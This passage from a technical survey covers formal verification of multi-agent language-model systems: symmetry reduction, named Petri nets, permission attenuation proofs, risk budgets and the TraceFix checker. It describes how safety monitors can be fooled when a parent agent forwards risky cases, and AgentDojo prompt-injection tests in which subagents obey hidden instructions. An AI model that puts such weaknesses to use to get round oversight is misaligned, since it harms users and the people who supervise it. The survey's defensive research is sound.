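Two agents with the same tools and permissions may still behave differently because they run on different language models or have read different text. These differences don't affect a safety proof that allows the language model to choose any available step. Suppose one idle worker takes the free lock on 99% of its turns and another on 1%. The formal model allows both workers to take the lock or wait, and doesn't specify how often they do either. Even a worker that never takes the lock fits the formal model, which may allow steps the worker never takes. *AgentVerify* likewise represents the language model's possible answers as alternative steps,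 without probabilities.

The choice of language model can still affect the rules indirectly. If an agent's file specifies Claude Code's automatic permission mode but the agent's language model does not support it, the agent keeps the main conversation's mode. Replacing the language model could therefore change which actions need a person's approval.

When copies behave differently, a proof that rules out deadlock shows only that some agent always has a permitted step. Whether the agent takes that step may depend on the text in its context.

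Differences between copies can greatly change how *likely* a failure is. Suppose five dining philosophers choose their first fork at the same moment, independently. If each chooses left with probability 0.9, the chance that they all choose the same side is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. If different contexts lead two of them to choose left with probability only 0.1, the chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.1³ × 0.9², or about 0.8%. An unrestricted model doesn't distinguish the two groups, because it only shows that all five philosophers *can* choose the same side in either one.

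DPBench provides some evidence that context has effects this large, since changing the prompt removed most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlocks. But every agent in a group had the same changed prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how far copies diverge when each has its own history. A probabilistic proof would need that measurement. Lomuscio and Pirovano's method, for instance, assigns fixed probabilities to the actions available in each local state. If two copies in the same local state choose differently because their contexts differ, one set of probabilities cannot describe both. The verifier would have to split the state by context, estimate new probabilities for each part, and repeat the work whenever the language model changed.

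## What can be proved about agents that are not interchangeable?

Counting all agents together can hide faults when some of them follow different rules. A verifier can still prove some properties of such a system by counting each kind of agent separately, using one template that allows everything any agent can do, finding a weaker form of symmetry, or tracking the agents' names.

### Counting each kind separately

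If every agent comes from one of finitely many templates, the verifier can give each template its own places in a Petri net. In the system where a merge needs both the merge lock and the test server, ordinary workers take the lock first and newcomers take the server first. The net for this system has one place for the free lock, one for the free server and, for each kind of worker, places for "idle", "holds one resource" and "merging".

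The backward search still finishes, because Dickson's lemma holds for any fixed number of places. Coverability usually cannot detect a deadlock, but in this system the search can find the one between the two kinds of agent. An ordinary worker that holds the lock and a newcomer that holds the server block each other whatever other agents are present, so the search can start from a state with at least these two agents.

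| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| an ordinary worker holds the lock, a newcomer holds the server | the deadlock itself |
| an ordinary worker holds the lock, the server is free, a newcomer is idle | the previous row, before the newcomer takes the server |
| an ordinary worker holds the lock, the server is free | the previous row, before the coordinator starts the newcomer |
| both resources are free, an ordinary worker is idle | the previous row, before the worker takes the lock |
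| both resources are free | the previous row, before the coordinator starts the worker |

Both resources are free at the start, so the system can reach the deadlock. If the coordinator never starts newcomers, every requirement on the list includes a newcomer. The initial state contains none, so the same search then proves that this deadlock is impossible.

Cutoffs also work when there are several kinds of agents, but the verifier needs a separate cutoff for each kind. The deletion argument for the merge lock kept only the two workers that merge at the same time. That argument fails if a supervisor can force the lock open, because deleting the supervisor also deletes the step that freed the lock for the second worker. A check with two workers therefore misses the violation unless it also includes a supervisor.

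Each additional kind of agent reduces the savings from counting. Ten agents with four states each have 286 count vectors if they are all of one kind, and 56 × 56 = 3,136 if they are split evenly between two kinds. If all ten follow different rules, counting saves nothing.

A kind can also have a single member. In *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012), Baier, Daum and colleagues analysed a lock whose waiting processes keep checking whether it is free. They followed one process individually and counted the others, which reduced a five-process model from 198,808,720 states to 8,606,543. That is a factor of about 23, close to the maximum of 4! = 24 for four interchangeable processes. They used a purpose-built program to analyse up to 10,000 processes, but they checked each size separately, so their results do not cover the sizes in between.

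The proof covers only the templates in the net. A template added later brings transitions that the search did not cover, and a single agent running it can block a system that was free of deadlock at every size. For a safety property, the verifier may not have to repeat the search. The merge lock is safe because the total number of *free* and *merging* tokens never exceeds one, so it is enough to check that every step of the new template preserves this limit. The supervisor fails this check because forcing the lock open adds a *free* token and removes none.

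The running system must also block any agent whose kind the proof does not cover. Claude Code's list of permitted kinds does not ensure this, because it restricts only the agent at the top of the tree.

### One template that allows everything

If there are too many kinds of agent to count separately, the verifier can model every agent with a single template that permits all their actions. This also covers unforeseen kinds, as long as the template permits everything they can do.

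Safety proofs transfer from such a template to the real agents. If the model includes every initial state and every step of the real system, then every run of the real system is also a run of the model. So if no run of the model reaches a forbidden state, no run of the real system does either. The argument still works if agents lose some of their actions during a run.

Emerson and Trefler (1999), in *From Asymmetry to Full Symmetry*, restate a more general rule that if one system simulates another, any property that holds on every run of the first also holds on every run of the second. But they consider only systems in which every state has a next step, which excludes global deadlock. Attie and Cocke (2022) make the same assumption in *Model Repair via Symmetry*. They repair a faulty model by deleting some of its steps, so they have to require separately that every remaining state keeps at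 least one next step.

Deadlock-freedom doesn't transfer, as the example of the lock and the test server shows. Suppose the common template lets a worker take either one first and return it before getting the other.

| Agent | Takes first | Can return it early |
|---|---|---|
| common template | either resource | yes |
| ordinary worker | merge lock | no |
| newcomer | test server | no |

Workers that follow the common template never deadlock, because a worker that holds one resource can always give it back. The real workers can do less than the template allows, so if an ordinary worker holds the lock and a newcomer holds the server, neither can return what it has and both are stuck.

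The opposite error, finding a deadlock that the real system does not have, is also possible. In the editing template, a busy worker can stop if no other worker is editing or if no other worker is testing, so two editors and two testers block each other. Suppose only one worker has the testing tool. That worker can always stop, because nobody else is testing, and once it has stopped, every editor can stop too. The real system therefore has no deadlock at any size, but a template that lets every worker test would still produce one with four workers.

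Extra actions thus let the model reach more states and make more steps possible in each state. A verifier can separate these two effects on deadlock by using the permissive template to find every state the system might reach, then checking that the real agents, with only their own actions, can take a step in each one. Passing this check rules out global deadlock, but a failure may be a false alarm because the real system might never reach the state where it occurs.

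### When the merged model is still exact

A verifier that counts two kinds of agents separately uses only the permutations that rearrange agents within each kind. With five agents of each kind, there are 5! × 5! = 14,400 of these, compared with 10! = 3,628,800 for ten interchangeable agents. In some systems, the verifier can still merge all states that differ only in the agents' names, even across kinds.

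Suppose the merged model has a step from one group of states to another whenever some state in the first group has a step to some state in the second. According to *Virtual Symmetry Reduction* (Emerson, Havlicek and Trefler, 2000), this merged model simulates the original even if the agents differ. A safety property proved in the merged model therefore also holds in the original, provided the property names no agent. The merged model must include every agent's steps, and applying the ordinary workers' rules to all agents would leave some of those steps out.

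For deadlock and progress, the merged model must also not add behavior that the original lacks. Emerson and Trefler give an example in which a reader and a writer share a resource. Each is idle, waiting or using the resource. They follow the same rules, except that only the writer may start if both are waiting. The system has eight reachable states, which merging reduces to five.

In the merged model, "two waiting" leads to "one waiting, one using". The writer's priority prevents the reader from taking this step, but the writer can take it from the same state, with the same result apart from the names. The merged model is therefore still exact here.

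Three conditions guarantee this in increasingly general cases.

| Form of symmetry | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| near | if a permutation turns a possible step into an impossible one, the step begins in a state that no permutation changes | one reader and one writer |
| rough | if an agent can take a step, then in every state with the same counts, the highest-priority agent in the same local state can take a matching step | many readers and writers with fixed priorities |
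| virtual | if a step would be possible under equal rules, some real step from the same state has the same result apart from names | changing priorities, or access to different resources |

With many readers and writers, a waiting writer can start if nobody is using the resource, while a waiting reader also needs all writers to be idle. When the resource is free, the highest-priority waiting agent can always start, because a writer has no other condition to meet and a reader has the highest priority only when no writer is waiting.

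"Equal rules" in the last row means that the verifier adds every step an agent could take if it were able to do what the others do. Emerson and colleagues prove that virtual symmetry is the most general condition under which the merged model matches the original model state by state. Virtual symmetry is easy to test when the agents differ only in who can make one particular move, such as from "idle" to "waiting". Whenever equal rules would allow this move, at least one agent in the same local state must actually be able to make it.

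This can apply to agents with different tools. Suppose there are three test servers, at least six workers have access to each, and a program lets at most two workers at a time wait for or use any one server. If fewer than two workers are waiting for or using server 1, at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 workers are busy, so at least one of the six with access to server 1 is idle. Whenever rules that treat all workers alike would let a worker without access join the queue, a worker with access can join instead. The merged model then only has to count how many workers are idle and how many are waiting for or using each server.

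Near, rough and virtual symmetry all preserve safety and progress properties that do not mention particular agents or kinds of agent, such as "if someone is waiting, someone eventually gets the resource". The merged model also has a global deadlock exactly when the original has one. But it no longer records which agent is a reader, so we cannot use it to check whether a reader ever starts while a writer is waiting.

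In open systems, virtual symmetry is easily lost. Suppose only some workers have permission to merge, and the coordinator has so far started only workers without it. The lock is free and a worker is idle, but none of the workers can merge. The merged model would still allow a merge, so a proof of progress based on it could be wrong. *Identification and Counter Abstraction for Full Virtual Symmetry* gives an efficient procedure for checking whether a system has virtual symmetry.

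### Symmetry between neighbours

Agents that communicate only with their neighbours may have little symmetry as a group. Philosophers in a ring, for example, can trade places only by rotation or reflection, but they all have the same surroundings. *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2018) uses these matching surroundings to check *local* properties, which concern a single agent and what it shares with its neighbours. An example is "a hungry philosopher eventually acquires both forks".

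Their condition is called *balance*. Two agents are balanced if they follow corresponding rules, their connections match one to one, and the neighbours at matching connections are balanced too. The verifier then needs to examine only one representative of each balanced group:

1. Find a statement about the representative's local state that is true at the start and that neither its own steps nor its neighbours' steps can make false. The neighbours have such statements too, which limit what they can do.
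2. Build a small model that contains the representative's own steps and every change its neighbours could make to the shared variables.
3. Check the local property in this model.

If a property of all runs holds in the small model, it holds for every agent in the group in the full system. If it fails in the small model, it may still hold in the full system, because the small model may allow combinations of local states that never occur together. If the agents are *outward-facing*, the property holds in the small model exactly when it holds for every agent in the group in the full system. Outward-facing roughly means that what an agent can do to its neighbours does not depend on its internal state.

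One representative agent is enough for a ring of any size, so a single check can cover all rings. A single check can also cover other families of networks built from a repeated pattern, although these may need several representatives. Agents need separate representatives if they have different rules or different surroundings.

The method cannot rule out global deadlock, which concerns all agents at once, or show that two distant workers never merge at the same time. It also requires the network to stay the same during a run. A clone that joins would change its neighbours' connections, and the balanced groups might change with them.

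### Tokens that carry names

Some rules compare agents' names, so the verifier cannot simply discard them. A *ν-net* (ν is the Greek letter nu) is a kind of Petri net in which each token carries a name. *Decision Problems for Petri Nets with Names* (2010) describes how transitions can create tokens with fresh names, move named tokens and require two tokens to have the same name. Names have no order or any other relation beyond being equal or different.

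A ν-net can represent a lock that records its holder, in a system where workers can make full copies of themselves. In the table below, *claiming* contains the workers whose conversation includes taking the lock, *holder* contains the name the lock stores, and *x* stands for any worker's name.

| Transition | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | a fresh name in *idle* |
| acquire | the *free* token, and *x* from *idle* | *x* in *claiming* and *x* in *holder* |
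| copy | *x* from *claiming* | *x* and a fresh name in *claiming* |
| release | *x* from *claiming* and *x* from *holder* | the *free* token, and *x* in *idle* |

After the steps *start*, *acquire* and *copy*, two workers claim the lock, but *holder* contains only the parent's name, so only the parent can release it. An ordinary Petri net would record two claims and one held lock, but not which worker holds it. Because *holder* never contains more than one name, two workers can never merge at once if the program lets only the worker named there merge, however many copies there are. The copy, however, can never become idle unless the designer adds a step for giving up a false claim.

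Coverability remains decidable for ν-nets. To compare two states, the verifier counts the tokens with each name in each place. One state is at least as large as another if the verifier can match each name in the smaller state to a separate name in the larger one that has at least as many tokens in every place. Every infinite sequence of states contains a state at least as large as an earlier one, so the backward search again finishes.

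Deciding coverability may take an extremely long time, however. *The Complexity of Coverability in ν-Petri Nets* (Lazić and Schmitz, 2016) shows that the problem is complete for "double Ackermann" time. The Ackermann function comes from repeatedly building faster-growing functions out of slower ones, and the double version repeats that construction starting from the Ackermann function. For ordinary Petri nets, exponential memory is enough. The double Ackermann bound describes the worst case, and the net for the lock above is tiny.

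Exact reachability is decidable for ordinary Petri nets but undecidable when tokens carry names, because a ν-net can imitate a two-counter machine's test for zero. Each counter has a current name, and its value is the number of tokens with that name. To test for zero, a transition replaces the current name with a fresh one. If the counter was not zero, its old tokens remain, and no later transition can match or remove them.

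The machine can empty its counters before it halts. The net can then reach the halt instruction with no counter tokens left only if every test was correct. An algorithm that could decide whether the net can reach that state would also decide whether the machine halts, which no general algorithm can do. So no general algorithm can tell whether a ν-net can reach a state in which certain places are empty. The partial deadlock after a crash is such a state, because no worker holds the lock and the lock is not free.

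Some agents run private teams, and modeling them might require tokens that are themselves small nets. *Nets-within-Nets through the Lens of Data Nets* (2025) finds that for one class of such nested nets, coverability is at least as hard as for ν-nets.

### Searching for errors among named clients

Phawade, Sheerazuddin and Prince (2026), in *Verification of Unbounded Client-Server Systems with Distinguishable Clients*, use ν-nets to model servers whose clients come and go. In their example, vehicles request a space from an automatic parking system. A vehicle parks and later exits if the system accepts its request, or exits without parking if the system rejects it. One transition adds vehicles with fresh names, and two others remove vehicles that have exited. The server is a token with the permanent name 0.

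Properties are written in a logic that uses one variable to refer to a client. The logic can state, for example, that every vehicle that requests a space eventually exits. Ordinary temporal logic would need a separate clause for each vehicle, and nobody knows beforehand how many there will be.

The logic can't refer to a particular vehicle or compare two vehicles, so it can't directly express that two workers never merge at once. A modeller could work around this by adding a transition that puts a token in a server place whenever two workers are merging, and checking that the place stays empty. All clients also follow the same rules and differ only in name. Phawade and colleagues suggest allowing several types of client as an extension.

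Their tool, UCSChecker, translates the net and the property into a formula and uses the Z3 solver to look for a violation within a limited number of steps and clients. With a bound of five, the four parking properties took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds each. Seven properties of a second example, a travel agency, took 0.025 to 0.032 seconds each. Phawade and colleagues knew of no similar tool to compare these times with. Users have to write the named arcs of the net by hand, which would be difficult for a large system.

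A violation found this way is a real run of the net, but finding none proves nothing about longer runs. Take the faulty lock program whose table has seven rows. The shortest violation has ten steps:

1. The first worker starts and takes the lock (two steps).
2. Seven more workers start, and the last of them overwrites the first worker's row (seven steps).
3. Another worker takes the lock (one step).

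A search of up to nine steps would therefore find no fault, even with no limit on the number of workers.

Progress properties are also a problem, because only an infinite run can show that a vehicle never exits. The tool represents such a run as a finite one that loops back to an earlier state. If new vehicles keep arriving with new names, the run may never return to an earlier state, in which case the search cannot represent it. Phawade and colleagues prove that their logic is decidable, but this result covers whether a formula can be true at all, not whether it holds in every run of a given net.

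A bounded search that finds no violation proves safety if the bound is at least the length of the shortest possible run to a violation. As Lazić and Schmitz explain, Rackoff's result gives such a bound for coverability in ordinary Petri nets, but it is doubly exponential, which is far too large for most searches. For ν-nets, the double Ackermann result implies that even a tower of exponentials would not be large enough in general. The backward search needs no bound on the length of runs, because it stops when it finds no new requirement.

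## Can permission limits hold through any number of agent creations?

Some properties, including limits on permissions, can be proved without counting agents or finding any symmetry between them. If a rule limits what each creation step may do, it is enough to prove the property for one arbitrary agent, no matter how many others there are or how much they differ.

*Attenuation* is the rule that a created agent receives no permission its creator lacks. For example, a coordinator that may read, edit and merge code can start a worker that may read and edit, and the worker can start a tester that may only read. None of them can start an agent that may send email.

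### Why the limit reaches every descendant

Let *P*(*a*) be the set of permissions that agent *a* has, and let *R* be the set that the first agent, the root, has at the start. The claim is that *P*(*a*) ⊆ *R* for every agent *a* at every point in every run. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run:

1. At the start, the root is the only agent, and its permissions are exactly *R*.
2. Suppose the claim holds and agent *x* now creates agent *y*. Attenuation gives *P*(*y*) ⊆ *P*(*x*), and *P*(*x*) ⊆ *R* already holds, so *P*(*y*) ⊆ *R*. Nobody else's permissions change.
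3. Every other step leaves permissions as they are or takes some away, so the claim still holds.

The argument doesn't rely on swapping agents, so the agents don't have to be interchangeable. They can have different tools, memories and language models, and can come from templates that somebody writes during the run. Full copies broke the merge lock's invariant, but they don't break the permission limit, because a copy has exactly its parent's permissions.

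Real systems can violate the second and third steps. In Codex, for instance, a new agent's file can set restrictions that differ from its creator's, so some program has to check that the new restrictions are no looser. If a user grants an agent a new permission during the run, the proof fails unless *R* already contained that permission.

The set *R* is also fixed at the start. If the root later loses a permission, its descendants may keep it without violating the claim. Every agent stays within its creator's *current* permissions only if each revocation reaches all descendants.

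### Letting a solver check the induction

A program can check this kind of proof. Padon, McMillan and colleagues (2016) describe one in *Ivy: Safety Verification by Interactive Generalization*. In Ivy, relations describe the state of a system. Here, has(*a*, *p*) means that agent *a* has permission *p*, and ceiling(*p*) means that *p* is in *R*. The claim then becomes a *quantified invariant*, a statement about all agents and all permissions:

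∀*a* ∀*p*: has(*a*, *p*) → ceiling(*p*)

Another formula describes the creation step, where has′ is the relation after the step. For every permission *p*, has′(*y*, *p*) implies has(*x*, *p*), and has′ agrees with has for every agent other than *y*.

The solver searches for a step that starts with the invariant true and ends with an agent *c* and a permission *q* for which has′(*c*, *q*) is true and ceiling(*q*) is false. If *c* is the new agent, its creator already had *q*, so ceiling(*q*) is true. If *c* is any other agent, it already had *q* itself, so ceiling(*q*) is again true and no step can break the invariant.

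Ivy keeps these questions within a restricted logic in which the solver always reaches an answer. In this logic, if a counterexample exists, there is one with no more objects than appear in the question, which here means at most three agents (*x*, *y* and *c*) and one permission. This resembles a cutoff, but it applies to a single step instead of whole runs.

A check can fail even when the system has no fault. Suppose each agent keeps a list of permissions for its children, and a new agent receives both the permissions on its parent's list and the list itself. The solver then finds a state in which *x* is within the ceiling but its list includes "send email". No run reaches that state if the root's list was within the ceiling, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. Ivy displays such a state, and the user can strengthen the invariant. Here, adding that every list is also within the ceiling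 makes the check succeed.

Finding the right invariant can still take human insight. The restricted logic also has no arithmetic, so it suits sets of permissions better than budgets, which require adding up amounts.

### Where a program can enforce the rule

The induction is only as good as the program that enforces attenuation. Three designs from 2026 place the check at different points.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose checking when an agent is created. Every agent has a signed identity card that lists the most it may ever do. When an agent asks for a child, a trusted program called the kernel verifies the chain of cards from the parent back to a central registry. It then checks that the requested permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the chain is not too long. The child's card expires no later than its parent's. For a chain of *n* creations, the permissions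 on the cards satisfy

*S*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to forge a signature to break this chain. But a signature only shows that nobody altered a card after it was issued. The subset relation holds because the kernel compared the two sets, and Zou and colleagues assume that both the kernel and the registry work correctly. Their paper proposes a design and leaves detailed proofs and performance measurements to later work.

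The check can instead take place at every request. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add delegations to an organisation's existing access rules as links in a graph. They prove that whenever the combined system allows an agent to use a resource in some way, three things are true:

- Some person has that permission under the original rules.
- A chain of currently valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
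- The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project, that covers the resource.

The theorem holds for any number of agents and any chain length. Its six conditions require, among other things, that every chain start with a person whom the original rules already allow to use the resource, and that agents be a separate type that those rules don't mention. In tests with up to about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, which raised the mean to as much as 2.2 times what it was without the agent rules.

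This guarantee limits an agent to what some person may do, which can be more than its creator may do. If a document reader should have fewer permissions than the planner that delegates to it, the designer must express that through scopes or conditions on the delegation. Ibrahim and Li let each application define when one scope is narrower than another.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) checks an agent's code before it runs. The language model responds to each request with a Haskell program, and a type checker rejects the program unless it has the type the caller specified. Haskell types also restrict what a program may do to the outside world, and one type, for instance, allows file access only through tokens. An agent with a token for a folder can derive one for a file inside it, but not for a file elsewhere. The program can start subagents, whose programs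 must fit the type expected at that point, so a subagent's limits are the same as its parent's or stricter.

The proof gives each agent call a bound on the depth of further calls. A call with bound 0 returns nothing, and a call with bound *n* + 1 may run a program whose own agent calls have bound *n* or less. Starting from the lowest level, the proof replaces every agent call with an ordinary function that queries the language model and type-checks the answer. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls, so any property that the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agents, whatever code the language model writes. The proof requires the developer's own code around the agents to be in the same language.

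### What a depth limit buys

The depth bound makes this induction end, but it allows a large number of agents. If each agent may create 10 children in total and the tree may be three levels deep below the root, there can be

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents

If each agent can create at most *b* children, down to depth *d*, there can be at most (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1) agents in total. Without a limit on children, the total has no maximum, even at depth 1. The bound in the typed language doesn't limit the total, since a generated program can start subagents in a loop. A limit of ten children *at a time* doesn't limit it either, because an agent can keep replacing those that finish.

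All 1,111 agents stay within the root's permissions, but each may still misuse the permissions it has. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 67%.

### A risk budget that descendants cannot copy

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) limits this combined risk directly. Agents may create any number of other agents inside a sandbox, where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. An agent needs approval before it takes an action that could cause the harm, such as deploying code. Each approval uses part of a risk budget δ for the whole tree.

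Let *H*ᵢ be the event that the *i*-th approved action causes harm. Before approving it, the system must set an allowance *a*ᵢ that is at least the probability of *H*ᵢ, given everything known at that moment. If the allowances never add up to more than δ, then

P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(*H*ᵢ) ≤ E[Σ *a*ᵢ] ≤ δ

The first inequality holds for a tree of any depth, even if the agents' harms are not independent. With a budget of 1% and an allowance of 0.1% per action, the system can approve ten actions. If it instead deducted 0.1% for each agent it created, it could create only ten agents, even if most of them never left the sandbox.

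A parent can also divide its budget among its children, as long as what it spends and what it passes on add up to no more than it had. Unlike a permission, a budget can't safely be copied to every child. With this limit, the same kind of induction shows that all descendants together never spend more than δ.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. The sandbox must prevent the harm, and the definition of harm must cover everything that matters. The allowances must also account for how actions are selected. Wang gives an example in which half of the candidate actions are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2*r*. A monitor that reports *r* for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent agent mostly forwards the difficult cases, and those are the dangerous ones, the true risk per approved action is 2*r*. In the example with ten actions, the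 total risk could then reach 2%, twice the budget. A monitor's risk score must therefore remain valid after such selection. Wang's numerical studies use synthetic data, so they don't measure the risk of deployed agents.

A simpler model in the same paper shows why it matters how many agents may act outside the sandbox. Suppose each agent with this authority creates ten candidates, and each candidate independently receives the authority with some fixed probability. Each agent that has the authority causes harm with probability 0.01%. Wang's formulas then give the following results for a tree of unlimited depth:

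| Chance that a candidate receives authority | Average number of children with authority | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | about 0.02% |
| 10% | 1 | about 1.5% |
| 20% | 2 | about 84% |

In the last row, making each agent safer hardly helps, because the tree usually keeps growing until something goes wrong. A depth limit would stop the growth, but the remaining risk could still be high, as in the example with 1,111 agents.

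### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the root may both read customer records and send messages to outsiders, and the invariant is that no created agent may do both. The root starts one agent that can only read the records and another that can only send messages. Attenuation and the invariant both hold, but the first agent writes a summary of the records to a shared file, and the second sends the summary to a stranger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include collective capabilities like this one, which no single agent has and nobody approved.

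Conversely, one agent can combine the permissions of several people. In Ibrahim and Li's system, Alice and Bob could both delegate to the same agent. If only Alice may read a document and only Bob may write to a public folder, their theorem allows the agent to do both. Each action traces back to a person with the right permission, although neither person could have copied the document into the folder alone.

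To rule out such leaks, a proof has to track the data. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova use an existing Haskell library, LIO, that labels data with who may see it and which sources influenced it. An agent that reads labelled data becomes subject to the data's restrictions. An agent can also pass the data on without reading it, and the sending tool then checks whether the label allows the recipient to see it. In the example above, the summary would carry the records' label, and the tool would refuse to send it to a stranger.

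They tested this on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. To simulate the worst case, they made every subagent that read such an instruction carry it out. Without the labels, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the language model. With them, none of 2,940 attacks succeeded, excluding 29 apparent successes that a manual review attributed to scoring errors. But the labels also blocked legitimate work. Each of the four models completed 8 to 10 of 21 attack-free tasks with the labels, and 14 to 18 without them. The protection also ends wherever data lose their labels, for example if the summary passes through an ordinary text file that an unlabelled program reads.

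Quantities can add up in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and starts two purchasing agents, each with the same permission. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it. Checking the remaining quantity and reserving the item must be one indivisible step, like taking the merge lock.

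Retries complicate this solution. After a timeout, the first purchase may have gone through even though the agent received no confirmation. Ordinary software can attach the same identifier to both attempts so the shop can detect the repeat. A language-model agent may instead change its plan and send a different request, which the shop would treat as a new purchase.

Zhou and Zhang also describe Bounded Agents, a system that records what has happened in a session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that someone has listed the right restrictions and that the system decides on requests one at a time.

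### Revocation can leave a lock held forever

Revoking a permission never violates the invariant, but it can block other agents. Suppose a worker holds the merge lock when an administrator revokes all its permissions, including the one to release the lock. No agent has a forbidden permission, and two workers never merge at once, but every other worker waits forever for the lock, as it would if the worker holding it had crashed.

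Passing revocations down the tree makes this more likely. In InterSAGE, revoking one agent's card also invalidates the cards of all its descendants, any of which may be holding a lock. Expiry can have the same effect, since a child's card expires no later than its parent's. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes single links in the delegation graph, so an agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain authorises it. This avoids some unnecessary interruptions.

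*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) discusses a similar problem for users. In its example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat and then has to send the applicant's documents. The letting agency's agent asks for too much private information, so a security monitor stops the process. This protects the data, but the user loses the deposit. The paper proposes attaching a compensating action to the permission itself, so that whoever receives permission to begin something also receives a way to undo it or finish it safely.

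An agent with permission to acquire the merge lock would also have permission to release it, and the permission to release would remain valid after the permission to acquire is revoked. The program that manages the lock should perform the release itself, because the revoked agent may have stopped running or may never release the lock. The program must also reject any further merge from that agent, as it would after a lock expires.

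The program must also decide when to release the lock. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a permission doesn't cancel a request that a service has already received. If the worker submitted its merge just before the revocation, the program has to find out whether that merge has finished before another worker can safely begin. If the service doesn't respond, the program can either keep the other workers waiting or risk two merges at once.

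## What do verification tools for language-model agents establish?

The proofs about the merge lock start from a three-step table that a person wrote. Language-model agents rarely have such a table. Their rules for working together are usually sentences in a prompt, so a verifier first needs a precise protocol and then a way to make the running agents follow it.

Whoever verifies a system also has to decide which properties to check. Allegrini and colleagues list such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events in a run. The lists make it harder to forget a requirement, but they prove nothing about a particular system until someone checks the properties against a model of it.

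### From a task description to a checked protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, let a language model write the protocol and a model checker look for faults in it:

1. The language model reads a task description. It lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which one agent may send another certain messages. A program checks that the list is consistent.
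2. The language model writes a short program for each agent, with steps such as sending a message or taking a lock. Where the agent could decide either way, the program contains both alternatives.
3. A translator turns these programs into TLA+, a language that describes systems by their states and steps. The model checker TLC then searches all reachable states.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads there. The language model uses this counterexample to repair the agents' programs, and TLC checks them again.
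5. When TLC finds no more violations, each agent receives its program as part of its instructions.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list from step 1 does not allow.

Step 2 treats the language model as free to choose any of the alternatives. TLC therefore also checks what happens when a reviewer agent asks for changes, even if that agent approves nearly every document.

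TLC checks four main properties: no two agents hold the same lock at once, the agents never reach a global deadlock, and, when all agents have finished, no lock is still held and no message is still unread.

In one task, four researcher agents write parts of a survey paper, a data analyst supplies figures, a reviewer comments and an editor assembles the result. In the first protocol, the analyst stopped after answering each researcher once. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer sends one part back for revision and the researcher who wrote it asks for new figures after the analyst has stopped. The researcher then waits for the analyst, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. The repaired analyst tracks which researchers have finished instead of counting requests. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found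 no violation.

Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on 48 tasks with three to seven agents each, using Claude Opus 4.6 to write the protocols. Thirty protocols (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Protocols for 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 for hard tasks. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five followed TLC searches that took too long, three followed syntax errors and one followed an unread message.

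All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed on the first attempt. One was the dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers, for which Opus 4.6 wrote a fixed order for picking up forks. In DPBench, by contrast, models often deadlocked when they played the philosophers themselves. Tasks with messages were harder, especially when agents could retry a step or send work back.

TLC checks only for global deadlocks. It can still find many partial ones, because if the other agents can all finish, some run ends with only the blocked agents left. It misses a partial deadlock if another agent can always take another step, such as a coordinator that keeps starting workers.

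### What a checked protocol changes at run time

To see whether the protocols help real agents, Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks in simulation. They compared four ways of coordinating the agents, using two OpenAI models and zero, one or two injected faults. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. In the first two arrangements, the agents had the same tools and instructions based on the protocol, but one added a monitor and the other relied on the prompt alone. In the third, a mediator program carried out all lock and message operations for the agents. In the fourth, the agents had only a shared chat room.

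The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs with deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that found a resource in use | Runs that met every goal | Average share of goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protocol and monitor | 8.8% | 3.2% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| protocol in the prompt only | 21.1% | 7.3% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| mediator | 4.5% | 1.9% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
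| chat only | 32.6% | 61.2% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

The mediator produced the fewest deadlocks but met every goal in fewer than half of the runs. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, whereas agents with a monitor could try something else.

With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of goals met fell by about 15 percentage points with a monitor or mediator, and by about 33 points in the other two arrangements. Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to the verified protocol. But the agents with only a prompt also had instructions based on the protocol, so the comparison is better evidence that enforcing the protocol helps than that verifying it does.

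A separate experiment isolated the effect of verification by comparing, for 15 tasks, a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, using the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock fell from 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) to 19 of 135 (14.1%), and the average share of goals met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was largest when injected faults forced the agents to retry.

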